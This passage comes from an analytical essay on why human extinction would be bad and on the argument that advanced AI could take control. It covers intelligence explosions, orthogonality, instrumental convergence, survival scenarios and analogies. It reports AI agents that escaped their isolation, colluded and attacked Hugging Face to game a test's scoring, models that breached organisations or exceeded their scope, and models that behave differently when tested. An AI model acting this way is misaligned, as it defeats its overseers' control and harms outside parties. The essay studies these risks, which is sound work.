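On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later aren't deprived of anything, because they never exist. Bostrom writes that for a utilitarian who holds this view, extinction is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse, and reducing the risk becomes "a very important but not completely dominating concern". The calculation still includes the deaths and the interrupted projects, but it excludes the 10²³ people who might have lived.

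Bostrom adds that some people alive now might live to enjoy an enormously better future, if medicine or some other technology stopped ageing in time, and he thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1 per cent. If he is right, people alive now have a huge stake in avoiding extinction, but also in fast progress, since most of them will otherwise die of old age first. A utilitarian who counts everybody should always choose safety over speed, but one who counts only people who will exist anyway has to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the deaths that delaying AI would cause, and could reasonably accept more risk.

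Parfit rejected person-affecting views because of what he called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government decides to use up its natural resources. The policy changes how people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a couple of centuries everyone alive is someone who would never have been born under a more careful policy. Their lives are poorer than those of the people who would have lived instead, but still worth living. The policy is therefore worse for nobody, so on a person-affecting view there is nothing wrong with it, but Parfit thought there must be something wrong with it.

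This is a serious problem for person-affecting views, but it doesn't show that extinction would be bad. In a later paper, Parfit argues that it would be better if the people who existed were those with better lives, even though never being born would not have been worse for them. But he grants in the same passage that we may doubt whether it would be better if *more* people existed, and the counting argument depends on the claim that it would.

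### Is it good to create happy people?

A thought experiment by the philosopher Jonathan Glover isolates that claim. In it, a pill makes everyone now alive as happy as possible but also infertile, so that they are the last generation, though nobody dies early. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) discusses Jeff McMahan's use of this case. McMahan thinks it would be worse if everyone took the pill. Since the pill benefits every existing person, he concludes that the explanation must lie in the people who could have had good lives and now won't. He says these people matter for their own sakes, and not just as contributions to a total.

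Roberts agrees that possible people matter for their own sakes, and that a good life is a benefit to the person who gets it. But she thinks McMahan also has to show that when someone loses this benefit by never existing, the loss counts against the outcome. She suggests that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it. Parents who have a child must try to give it a good life, but they were never obliged to have it. On this view, extinction is neither better nor worse than survival, other things being equal. The view is a version of the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that we are in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

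McMahan replies that if a child's future misery is a reason not to create it, as nearly everyone accepts, then by parity a child's future happiness should be a reason to create it. Roberts answers that the miserable child exists in the world where it suffers, while the happy child who is never born doesn't exist in the world where it misses out. This difference may explain why we should treat the two children differently, or it may only redescribe the asymmetry. Roberts claims only that McMahan can't rule out the explanation without assuming what he set out to show.

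If neutrality is correct, Parfit's main reason for distinguishing the two wars fails. This weakens the public case less than one might expect, because the extinction that lecturers warn about, unlike Glover's pill, would kill people who exist and want to live. The case against permanent disempowerment is even stronger, since there would still be people for whom it was bad.

Rejecting neutrality also leads to a problem. If every additional life worth living makes the world better, then a big enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with superb lives. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it is hard to avoid. The argument starts with a population in which everyone is very well off. A separate group is then added, unknown to the first, whose lives are worse but still worth living. It is hard to say that their existence makes things worse.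 Bringing both groups to the same level, so that the worse-off group gains more than the better-off group loses, then looks like an improvement. Repeated many times, these steps appear to lead to the enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit thought one could resist the argument because "not worse than" need not mean "at least as good as", but he admitted that he had not found a theory that solved all of these problems. A lecturer who multiplies by 10³⁸ is relying on a principle that Parfit could not accept without qualification.

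### What if the future is bad?

Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living. He calls this "a weak assumption", because people commonly think that even present lives are worth living, and because a civilisation that could settle other galaxies could probably provide decent conditions. But it might not provide them, and a very large future could contain very large amounts of suffering as well as happiness.

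Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance of a future worth +100 and a 40 per cent chance of one worth −100. The expected value is 60 − 40 = 20, so survival is worth a lot. If the bad future is twice as bad, the expected value is 60 − 80 = −20, and the same reasoning favours allowing extinction. People who are neutral about creating happy people may face a harder problem here than utilitarians. If future misery counts against survival but future happiness doesn't count for it, even a mostly happy future could be worse than none. Roberts has a related but opposite worry about McMahan's view, which is that if extinction is the worst outcome, it may still be the worst even when survival would make life terrible for a great many people.

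Extinction would kill everyone now living, which is a reason to prevent it whatever we expect of later centuries, though someone sure of a terrible future might think that reason was outweighed. Ord's argument from humanity's potential also still partly holds, because it requires only that good futures are within reach, not that the average future is good. While people survive and have control, they can try to change a future that is going badly, which is impossible after extinction. The value of that ability depends on whether those in charge would want to use it. The argument doesn't support survival under every condition, including permanent tyranny.

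### Do ordinary people share Parfit's judgement?

Parfit was right about what most people think. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78 per cent said it would. The same people averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral, when asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence.

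The researchers then ran a version of Parfit's comparison with 1,251 British participants. The three outcomes were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills 100 per cent. They replaced Parfit's 99 per cent with 80 to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order then said which difference was greater, that between no catastrophe and 80 per cent or that between 80 and 100 per cent. Only 23 per cent chose the second difference, the answer Parfit would have given.

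Other participants were randomly assigned one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. In the third, the researchers kept the original outcomes but told participants to consider the long-term consequences, and explained that humanity could recover from anything short of extinction. In the fourth, if humanity survived, it would have a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the full experiment with 855 Americans, and ran the original and utopian versions with 196 Oxford students and with 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage who agreed with Parfit among those who put the outcomes in the expected order.

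| Participants | Original | Zebras | Sterilisation | Long-term prompt | Utopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 44 | 47 | 50 | 77 |
| American public | 19 | 35 | 29 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students | 37 | — | — | — | 77 |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86 | — | — | — | 95 |

Schubert and his colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the long term. When the immediate harm is less gripping, as in the zebra and sterilisation versions, more people notice what is special about losing the last 20 per cent. The evidence from the sterilisation version, the closest of the four to Glover's pill, is mixed because the difference from the original version was not statistically significant in the American sample.

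The effect of the long-term prompt has another possible explanation. The original version doesn't say that the survivors would recover. Someone who assumed that civilisation would never come back after losing 80 per cent of its people had good reason to see less difference between the two catastrophes, and the prompt corrected that assumption as well as drawing attention to the future. The utopian version also promises recovery, but it removes war, crime and sadness too, and adds that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Responses to it show that people can be brought to agree with Parfit, but not whether they were moved by the number of happy lives or by the loss of everything humanity had made. Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were also more likely to agree with him, which the researchers call suggestive, but this isn't evidence that he was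 right.

*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports newer surveys, in which 66 to 70 per cent of participants in three samples, two American and one Chinese, thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Another 7 to 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. The Americans who rated possible reasons gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. These are closer to Ord's reasons than to Bostrom's arithmetic. In a separate American sample, preventing extinction ranked sixth out of eight social priorities, just below law and order.

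## The argument that advanced AI could take control from humans

However bad extinction would be, it is a reason to worry about AI only if AI could cause it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, reduce the argument that it could to two premises:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

If both premises are true, AI will destroy humanity. The three philosophers aren't certain of either premise, but they use them to challenge optimists, because anyone who expects humanity to survive must think at least one is false and should be able to explain why. Premise 1 is the capability step of the public case, and premise 2 is the conflict step.

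Both premises are broader than they sound. An AI system counts as "extremely powerful" if it has the abilities it would need to threaten humanity's survival. "Destroy" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The term excludes a world where AI governs but people still run their own lives, although many lecturers would call that a takeover. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, and premise 1 is much easier to accept over that period than over the next few decades.

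### Machines that design better machines

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work would design better machines than people can. Those machines would in turn design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for this kind of feedback:

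dA/dt = k × Aʳ

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the capability of the best AI, dA/dt is how fast it grows, k is a constant, and r depends on how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is less than 1, growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before. With r at 2, for example, if the first doubling takes six months, the second takes three months and the third six weeks, and the curve goes to infinity after a year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. People who use such models think AI might follow the curve for long enough to far surpass human ability.

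The philosopher David Chalmers argues that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which would make growth exponential or faster. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than the average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries remained. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but could not have done his work.

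Bostrom defines the rate of progress in AI as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. If a smarter AI contributes proportionately more effort and the difficulty stays the same, growth is exponential. To get faster than exponential growth, Bostrom assumes that the work becomes easier as AI becomes smarter. He supports this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer hardware capacity, which he treats as the product of roughly constant effort. But Thorstad cites economists who found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, so the industry kept up the pace only by putting far more money and people into it.

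Thorstad expects good ideas to get harder to find in AI research, as they do in most fields. American regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and less than one in the 2000s. Using machines as researchers wouldn't remove this problem, since easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. A single bottleneck can also hold back progress. If nine-tenths of a job becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole job gets only ten times faster.

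The obvious bottleneck for AI research is computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. If it can, a growing population of AI researchers might keep accelerating progress on existing hardware. But if new ideas need large experiments to test them, a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same machines, and self-improvement would stall.

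Thorstad's last reason is that enormous gains in hardware have brought only modest gains in performance. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew by a factor of 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only a steady rise in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Ord shows that the chess example is weaker evidence than it seems, because Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the basic measure. The scale that matters for an intelligence explosion is one that tracks the ability to design AI, and nobody has such a scale.

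Ord nevertheless agrees with Thorstad that growth towards infinity is unlikely, but for a different reason. His argument concerns how long each loop takes, from one AI to the successor it helps to build. If the first loop takes ten months and each later loop takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the whole infinite series takes 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 months. But if no loop can take less than, say, a week, infinitely many loops take infinitely long, however much each one improves the AI. Ord thinks there is very probably such a minimum. An AI can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, but training a new model takes months and designing a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. He considers it plausible that growth would speed up as machines took over the research, settle at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

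Self-improvement could still be dangerous. If AI made research just ten times faster, a decade of progress would happen every year, and governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the same example. Thorstad's own bottleneck arithmetic allows for a tenfold gain, since speeding up nine-tenths of the work is enough. Premise 1 doesn't require superintelligence, because Cappelen and colleagues also consider a future in which millions of AI systems of roughly human ability run much of the economy and many of the weapons.

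Thorstad welcomes these more modest arguments but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI improves gradually, competitors and governments have time to react, so it is harder to see how one system would come to dominate the world. If the systems are not all-powerful, proponents have to explain how they would cause human extinction, when even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably fail to. And if the danger is far in the future, safety work done today may be useless by the time it arrives. The second demand is the hardest to meet, and most lectures don't address it.

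### AI as a technology like electricity

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenge premise 1 in a different way. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. They call AI "normal" as a description of current systems, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice about how to treat it. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. Kapoor has also presented the argument publicly, in a podcast recording that Authors Alliance invited people to attend live (*Future Knowledge live recording*, 2026).

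In slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates three stages of a new technology. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In diffusion, people adopt the product and slowly rearrange their work around it. Tests of AI models measure the method and don't show whether the products are useful. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, institutions and regulators hold back adoption, often for decades. A surprising test score therefore doesn't mean the world is about to change.

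Business surveys partly support this view. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40 per cent of large companies were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share of companies that saw any effect on their profits stayed at 37 per cent.

The forum post *ai is not normal technology* correctly objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first without being like earlier technologies. A more specific problem is that slow diffusion delays only the effects of AI that depend on hospitals, banks and factories choosing to use it. It doesn't delay a company that uses AI to build its next AI, or an agent with an internet connection that does something nobody asked it to do. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case about how soon AI will transform the economy, but it is weaker evidence about how soon a laboratory could build something it can't control.

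### How far the machines had come by late 2026

At the end of 2025, a sceptic could still argue that no AI had ever shown sustained, open-ended self-improvement without human direction (*Humanity in the Age of AI*, 2025). Even when AI systems competed against themselves or evolved, people defined the goal and the range of possible changes, and the measured trends showed no sudden acceleration.

Since then AI has taken over much of the work of building AI. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic said that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and it used its own models to produce the ratings. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct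 open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

The sceptics' claim is still true as worded, because people still set the direction and judge the results. But it is much less reassuring than it was, because the feedback Good described has started.

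Thorstad had challenged his opponents to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. The obvious candidate is METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR put it at one hour for a leading model of early 2025 and at least 16 hours for a model it tested in early 2026. METR can't reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. But Ord warns against treating the time horizon as a measure of intelligence. It resembles an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs before it fails, which would be infinite for a machine that never made a mistake, however narrow its job.

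Thorstad mentions another option, which is to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar tasks, using puzzles by the researcher François Chollet. People can solve every environment in the latest version, ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation reports that the best AI score rose from about 0.5 per cent in March 2026 to 62.7 per cent in September, under test conditions it considers comparable. Results like this make it hard to believe that AI will stop improving soon, well short of human ability. They don't answer Thorstad's main point, because a test with a maximum score of 100 per cent can't show that growth will continue until machines are a thousand times more intelligent than we are.

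### From power to conflict

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom states it, holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, and a system could be superb at this even if its only final goal were, say, to calculate as many correct digits as possible. The thesis therefore challenges anyone who accepts premise 1 but counts on a very intelligent machine to be wise, and so kind.

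Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro both defend the instrumental convergence thesis, which extends Hinton's point about smaller goals. It holds that some means, such as survival, resources and power, help with almost any goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) includes self-improvement among these means. This connects the two premises, because a system with almost any goal has a reason to make itself more capable.

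Together these claims lead towards premise 2 as follows:

1. An AI system pursues goals over long periods and is powerful enough to defeat human attempts to stop it.
2. Its intelligence doesn't guarantee that its goals leave room for people.
3. Its developers can't reliably give it the goals they intend, so it may have others.
4. Whatever its goals are, it will probably achieve more of them if it has more resources and nobody switches it off.
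5. People need some of the same resources, and they want to keep the ability to switch it off.
6. So the system has a reason to take resources and control from people.
7. Nothing else the system cares about outweighs this reason.
8. So it takes control.

The orthogonality thesis appears only in step 2, where it removes one reason to expect good goals but doesn't show that bad goals are likely. Steps 3 and 7 need much more support. Step 7 is easy to miss because "it has a reason to" sounds like "it will". Most people have a reason to steal, since money helps with nearly everything, but most don't, because they also care about other things or fear the consequences. An AI that cared even a little about people might likewise leave them enough to live on.

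*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives two reasons for step 3. Developers may reward the wrong thing, as Russell and Soares warned. Even if they reward the right behaviour, they can't see why the system behaves that way, and many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Testing is a weaker safeguard than it used to be, because leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently when they do.

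Cappelen and colleagues add that companies want AI workers who will promote the company's interests, often at the expense of its rivals, so developers will build systems for conflict with at least some people. But companies want the same from human employees, and this doesn't show that an AI would turn against everybody. Their argument about selection is better. An AI that had no interest in humans and left to study the stars would be harmless but also useless to the people who had paid for it, so they would keep building until they had a system that was useful, ambitious and possibly dangerous.

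Rendall and colleagues think the main danger is that an AI could harm people as a by-product, without hating them, for example by using up something they need. They also describe how people and an AI could come into conflict even if both would prefer peace. People who fear that the AI will become too strong might consider shutting it down. The AI would expect this, and each side would then have a reason to strike first.

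### Critics of the conflict step

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds, including asking whether their goals are worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end. A machine with general intelligence could question its goals and might give up a harmful one. A machine with only instrumental intelligence couldn't do this, so we can't assume that it would outperform people at everything.

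One reply is that an AI able to question its goal might still keep it. It could understand every argument against the goal and remain unmoved, as some very intelligent people do. Rendall and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about whether all sufficiently intelligent beings would reach the same moral conclusions, and that a machine which reached them might not act on them. Thorstad raises a similar doubt about orthogonality in a footnote, but adds the condition that the machine must have suitable moral motivation, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

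Another reply is to use the instrumental sense throughout. A system that was far better than people at hacking, persuasion and engineering might be able to take control without ever considering what life is for. This avoids the ambiguity, but the argument for premise 1 then has to be about those particular skills and can no longer rely on Good's claim about "all the intellectual activities of any man". Müller and Cannon have found a fault in how people often state the argument, but it doesn't defeat every version.

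Critics have also examined the mathematics behind instrumental convergence. In a toy case, an agent must choose between a door that leads to it being switched off and a door that lets it choose any of three other outcomes. If we know nothing about what the agent wants, and each of the four endings is equally likely to be its favourite, the chance that it chooses the second door is three in four. Several researchers have proved theorems that extend this result to far more complicated situations, and some present them as evidence that AI will seek power.

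In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow studies agents with randomly chosen desires. He finds that rationality alone biases such agents towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and give them more options later. He finds no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concludes that his results support the prediction of catastrophe only weakly. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad argues that the leading theorems do not establish that real AI systems would try to disempower humanity.

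The toy case shows why one might agree with them. The agent behind the second door has more choices, but it hasn't taken anything from anyone. The three-in-four figure comes entirely from the number of outcomes and the assumption that each is equally likely to be the favourite. Real developers don't choose goals at random, and their systems don't always find the best means to their goals.

Defenders of the argument can grant all this, because they don't have to rely on theorems. Developers deliberately train systems to complete long tasks despite obstacles, and being switched off is an obstacle. Gallow also asks why an intelligent system must have desires at all, and Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibility that a system without them would be indifferent and therefore harmless. An intelligent system may not need desires, but companies are building systems that act as if they had them,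 because such systems sell. The case for step 4 therefore depends on what developers train AI to do, and evidence about real systems is more relevant to it than proofs about random ones.

### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. METR investigated the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from each other, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

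This was the most striking of several incidents that year. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Rendall and colleagues cite the Hugging Face case as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. The case supports step 3, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack. It also gives step 4 some support, because the agents gained access to computers and cooperated to achieve something else. Critics can no longer say that such behaviour occurs only in invented scenarios like the fictional company in Evans's lecture.

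But the agents' task was hacking, so they didn't come up with the idea of breaking into computers on their own, though they did go after the wrong target. As far as METR could tell, they were cheating to get a good score, which doesn't yet amount to wanting lasting power over the people testing them. The incidents show that step 6 can be true of existing systems in a small way, but not that such motives would grow into an attempt to rule people, or that the attempt would succeed.

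They also provide mixed evidence about human control. People did discover what had happened and contain the agents. But according to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not learn that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face, the victim, had publicly announced the attack.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen and colleagues think the usual debate makes the sceptics' task too easy, since any detailed story of disaster sounds far-fetched. They instead ask how humanity could survive, and find four main stories. Premise 1 fails if there is a technical plateau, where the science proves too hard for anyone to build an extremely powerful AI, or a cultural plateau, where humanity bans such research. Premise 2 fails through alignment, where powerful systems do not have the goal of destroying us, or through oversight, where some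 do but we reliably detect them and switch them off.

Recent progress makes the technical plateau hard to defend as a near-term forecast, and even harder to defend over thousands of years. A cultural plateau would require governments to agree that AI is an existential threat, give up its benefits, and trust each other not to cheat, since whoever continued while the others stopped could gain enormously. Bans on chemical weapons and taboos against human cloning show that the world can sometimes give up a technology, though neither has been tested over a thousand years.

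Cappelen and his co-authors think an accident might bring about a ban when argument could not, so preventing a small disaster could allow a larger one. In one of their scenarios, a safety device stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody halts the research, and in 2040 a stronger system defeats the device and destroys humanity. They recommend making political use of accidents that occur, but they don't recommend letting accidents happen, since accidents do harm and might not lead to a ban. The Hugging Face attack hasn't led to one so far. According to Axios, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and then resumed it.

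The alignment story requires only that AI have no reason to get rid of us, even if it doesn't share our values. AI might leave us to flourish in something like a wildlife reserve, or leave us the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. Steps 3 to 7 are the case against this story. Cappelen and his co-authors suggest that if this story is our best hope, we should treat AI systems well and perhaps give them rights, so that they have less reason to fight us.

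Oversight has to work for a very long time. Suppose that each year, independently of other years, there is a one in a thousand chance that some AI escapes control and destroys humanity. The chance of disaster within a thousand years is then 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At one in ten thousand a year, it is still about 10 per cent. The annual risk could fall towards zero if AI helps to make AI safer. Cappelen and his co-authors answer that developers would use any extra safety to build something more powerful, as they have done so far, and that safety measures would sometimes lag behind.

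### Multiplying the chances of failure

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories comes true, so disaster requires all four to fail. The philosophers compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where the first head saves us. Let t, c, a and o be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight succeed, each on the assumption that the ones before it have failed. Then

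P(destruction) = (1 − t) × (1 − c) × (1 − a) × (1 − o).

If each story has a 50 per cent chance, the result is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent. The table gives this and four other examples from Cappelen and colleagues.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
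| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist rates each story nine times as likely as the pessimist does, but the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. Ordinary disagreements about individual stories become very large when multiplied. A person who is unsure, and gives every story between 5 and 25 per cent, gets a chance of destruction anywhere from about 32 to 81 per cent.

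Each story's probability should assume that the earlier stories have failed, which is easy to forget. Oversight matters only if alignment has already failed, and the overseers then face powerful systems that have a reason to deceive them. Someone who gives oversight an even chance in general might give it only 20 per cent in that situation, which would raise the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25 per cent to 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8). The correction can also lower the figure, because a ban may become more likely once it is obvious that dangerous AI is possible.

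Cappelen and his co-authors conclude that the chance of destruction is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance is left with a 20 per cent chance that both fail, and can keep the total risk below 5 per cent only by giving alignment and oversight together at least a 75 per cent chance of working. They consider this a lot of confidence. A reader convinced by their objections to alignment and oversight would agree, but one who thinks that people usually fix dangerous products might find 75 per cent reasonable. The figure also depends on the list being complete. A fifth story with an even chance of success would halve every number in the last column. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith uses the same method, multiplying the probabilities of the steps towards disaster, and the result is only as reliable as those probabilities.

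The estimate also depends on the period it covers. A person who is sure that AI will eventually become extremely powerful, but doubts that it will do so within thirty years, might put the chance of a technical plateau at 5 per cent over the next few thousand years and 70 per cent over the next thirty. If that person gives each of the other three stories an even chance, the chance of destruction is 11.9 per cent over the long period and 3.75 per cent over the short one. An audience that hears a single figure needs to know which period it covers.

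## What the analogies and thought experiments prove

Lecturers usually present the conflict argument through analogies rather than in numbered steps. They say that we are raising a tiger cub, or that we may end up like the gorillas. Sceptics respond by comparing AI to aeroplanes and electricity. Audiences remember these comparisons, so it helps to know how to tell a good one from a bad one.

### How an argument from analogy works

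In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing new drugs for muscle spasms when one of them made the tails of his mice curve into an S. Researchers had seen this effect only with morphine. The new drug's chemical structure also resembled morphine's, so he guessed that it might relieve pain too, and later tests on animals and people proved him right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives this example and the general form of the argument. A familiar case and a new case are alike in some known respects, and the familiar case has a further feature, so the new case plausibly has it too.

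*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a match between two systems of relations, whether or not the things related are alike, so an analogy between a computer and a gorilla does not fail just because they look nothing like each other.

Counting similarities is a poor way to judge arguments from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars is more like Antarctica today than it was 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but life was more likely then because cold makes life harder. The philosopher Mary Hesse instead tested an analogy by asking whether the shared features cause the result in the familiar case. Paul Bartha, a later philosopher, asks whether the features and the result are clearly connected in some way, and whether any critical difference would break that connection in the new case.

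According to Stellar Moments, Hinton said in Hobart that he had asked the AI model GPT-4 why a compost heap is like an atom bomb. GPT-4's answer was that both are chain reactions that grow exponentially. They do share this feature, and it causes the heat in both. But the two reactions differ so much in speed and energy that a compost heap poses no comparable danger.

### Gorillas and ants

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the gorilla comparison well known. Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on the gorillas themselves. According to *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford Martin School's notice for the book, our fate would depend on the machines in the same way. Russell named this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible*. In a passage Emmons quotes, Russell says that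 ten million years ago the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the line that led to humans, and he asks how the gorillas feel about it now.

Intelligence is a large part of why humans threaten gorillas, but not all of it. For most of their 200,000 years, humans had brains much like ours and were little threat to gorillas. To become a serious threat, they also needed large populations and knowledge built up over many generations. The comparison is therefore weaker for a single clever machine in a laboratory than for AI that runs as thousands of copies and pools what they learn, which is how Hinton describes digital minds.

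The comparison also supports a weaker conclusion than extinction. Information Matters points out that mountain gorillas almost died out in the 1980s, and that conservation has since brought them back to around 1,000. A species at the mercy of a more intelligent one could therefore die out or survive. Even if it survived, it would be disempowered, since even well-protected gorillas don't decide how much forest they get.

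Humans harmed gorillas for particular reasons, such as wanting their land, but the comparison includes no such reason for AI to harm people. Stephen Hawking tried to supply one with an example, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, in which someone in charge of a hydroelectric project floods an anthill without hating ants. This explains how harm can come without malice. But the person in charge is completely indifferent to ants, and whether a superintelligence would be indifferent to people is the point in dispute.

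### Why AI is not simply a rival species

Gorillas had no say in what humans became, and the Taipei Times (2024) notes that their ancestors gave rise to the human line by pure chance, whereas AI is no accident. Russell and Bostrom, who both made the gorilla comparison, knew this. Russell added "accidentally, to be sure" when he described the gorillas' ancestors, and Bostrom wrote that we have one advantage because "we get to make the first move".

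Unlike gorillas, which had no control over how humans developed, people design AI systems and can test and change them before release. They train these systems on human writing, from which the systems pick up human ideas about what is kind or fair. People also decide where to use the systems, and have no reason to keep buying one that harms them. Noema, which considers extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, argues that researchers have several natural checkpoints at which they can reduce the risk.

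The reply is that developers control the training but not exactly what the system ends up aiming at. Soares's comparison with evolution and birth control supports this. Training and evolution both reward results without specifying motives, and in humans this does seem to be why motives can fail to produce the results evolution rewarded.

AI development also differs from evolution in important ways, because developers can to some extent plan what they build, look inside it and correct it afterwards. The evolutionary analogy therefore shows that a mismatch is possible, but not how large it will be in AI. Better evidence comes from AI itself, such as the model in Evans's lecture that gave poisonous advice after training on faulty maths answers.

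Imprecise control is sometimes good enough. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing about genes, and most dogs are friendly. But breeders could deal with the vicious ones because those dogs weren't smarter than their owners. Training an AI on human writing doesn't guarantee good behavior either, since human writing contains plenty of blackmail. And a checkpoint works only if the AI can't get around it. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face from one another, but the agents got around the isolation.

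The difference between a product and a rival species matters. Nobody can infer the chance of disaster from the fate of gorillas, because gorillas had no influence over humans, while developers have a great deal over the AI systems they build. It is still unclear whether that influence will be enough when the systems are more capable than the developers.

### Midas and the paperclip maker

In the Greek legend, the god Dionysus promised King Midas whatever he asked for. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell uses the story to illustrate what can happen when machines pursue a carelessly chosen objective, which he calls the King Midas problem. Around 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was already using the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water, to warn about automatic machines.

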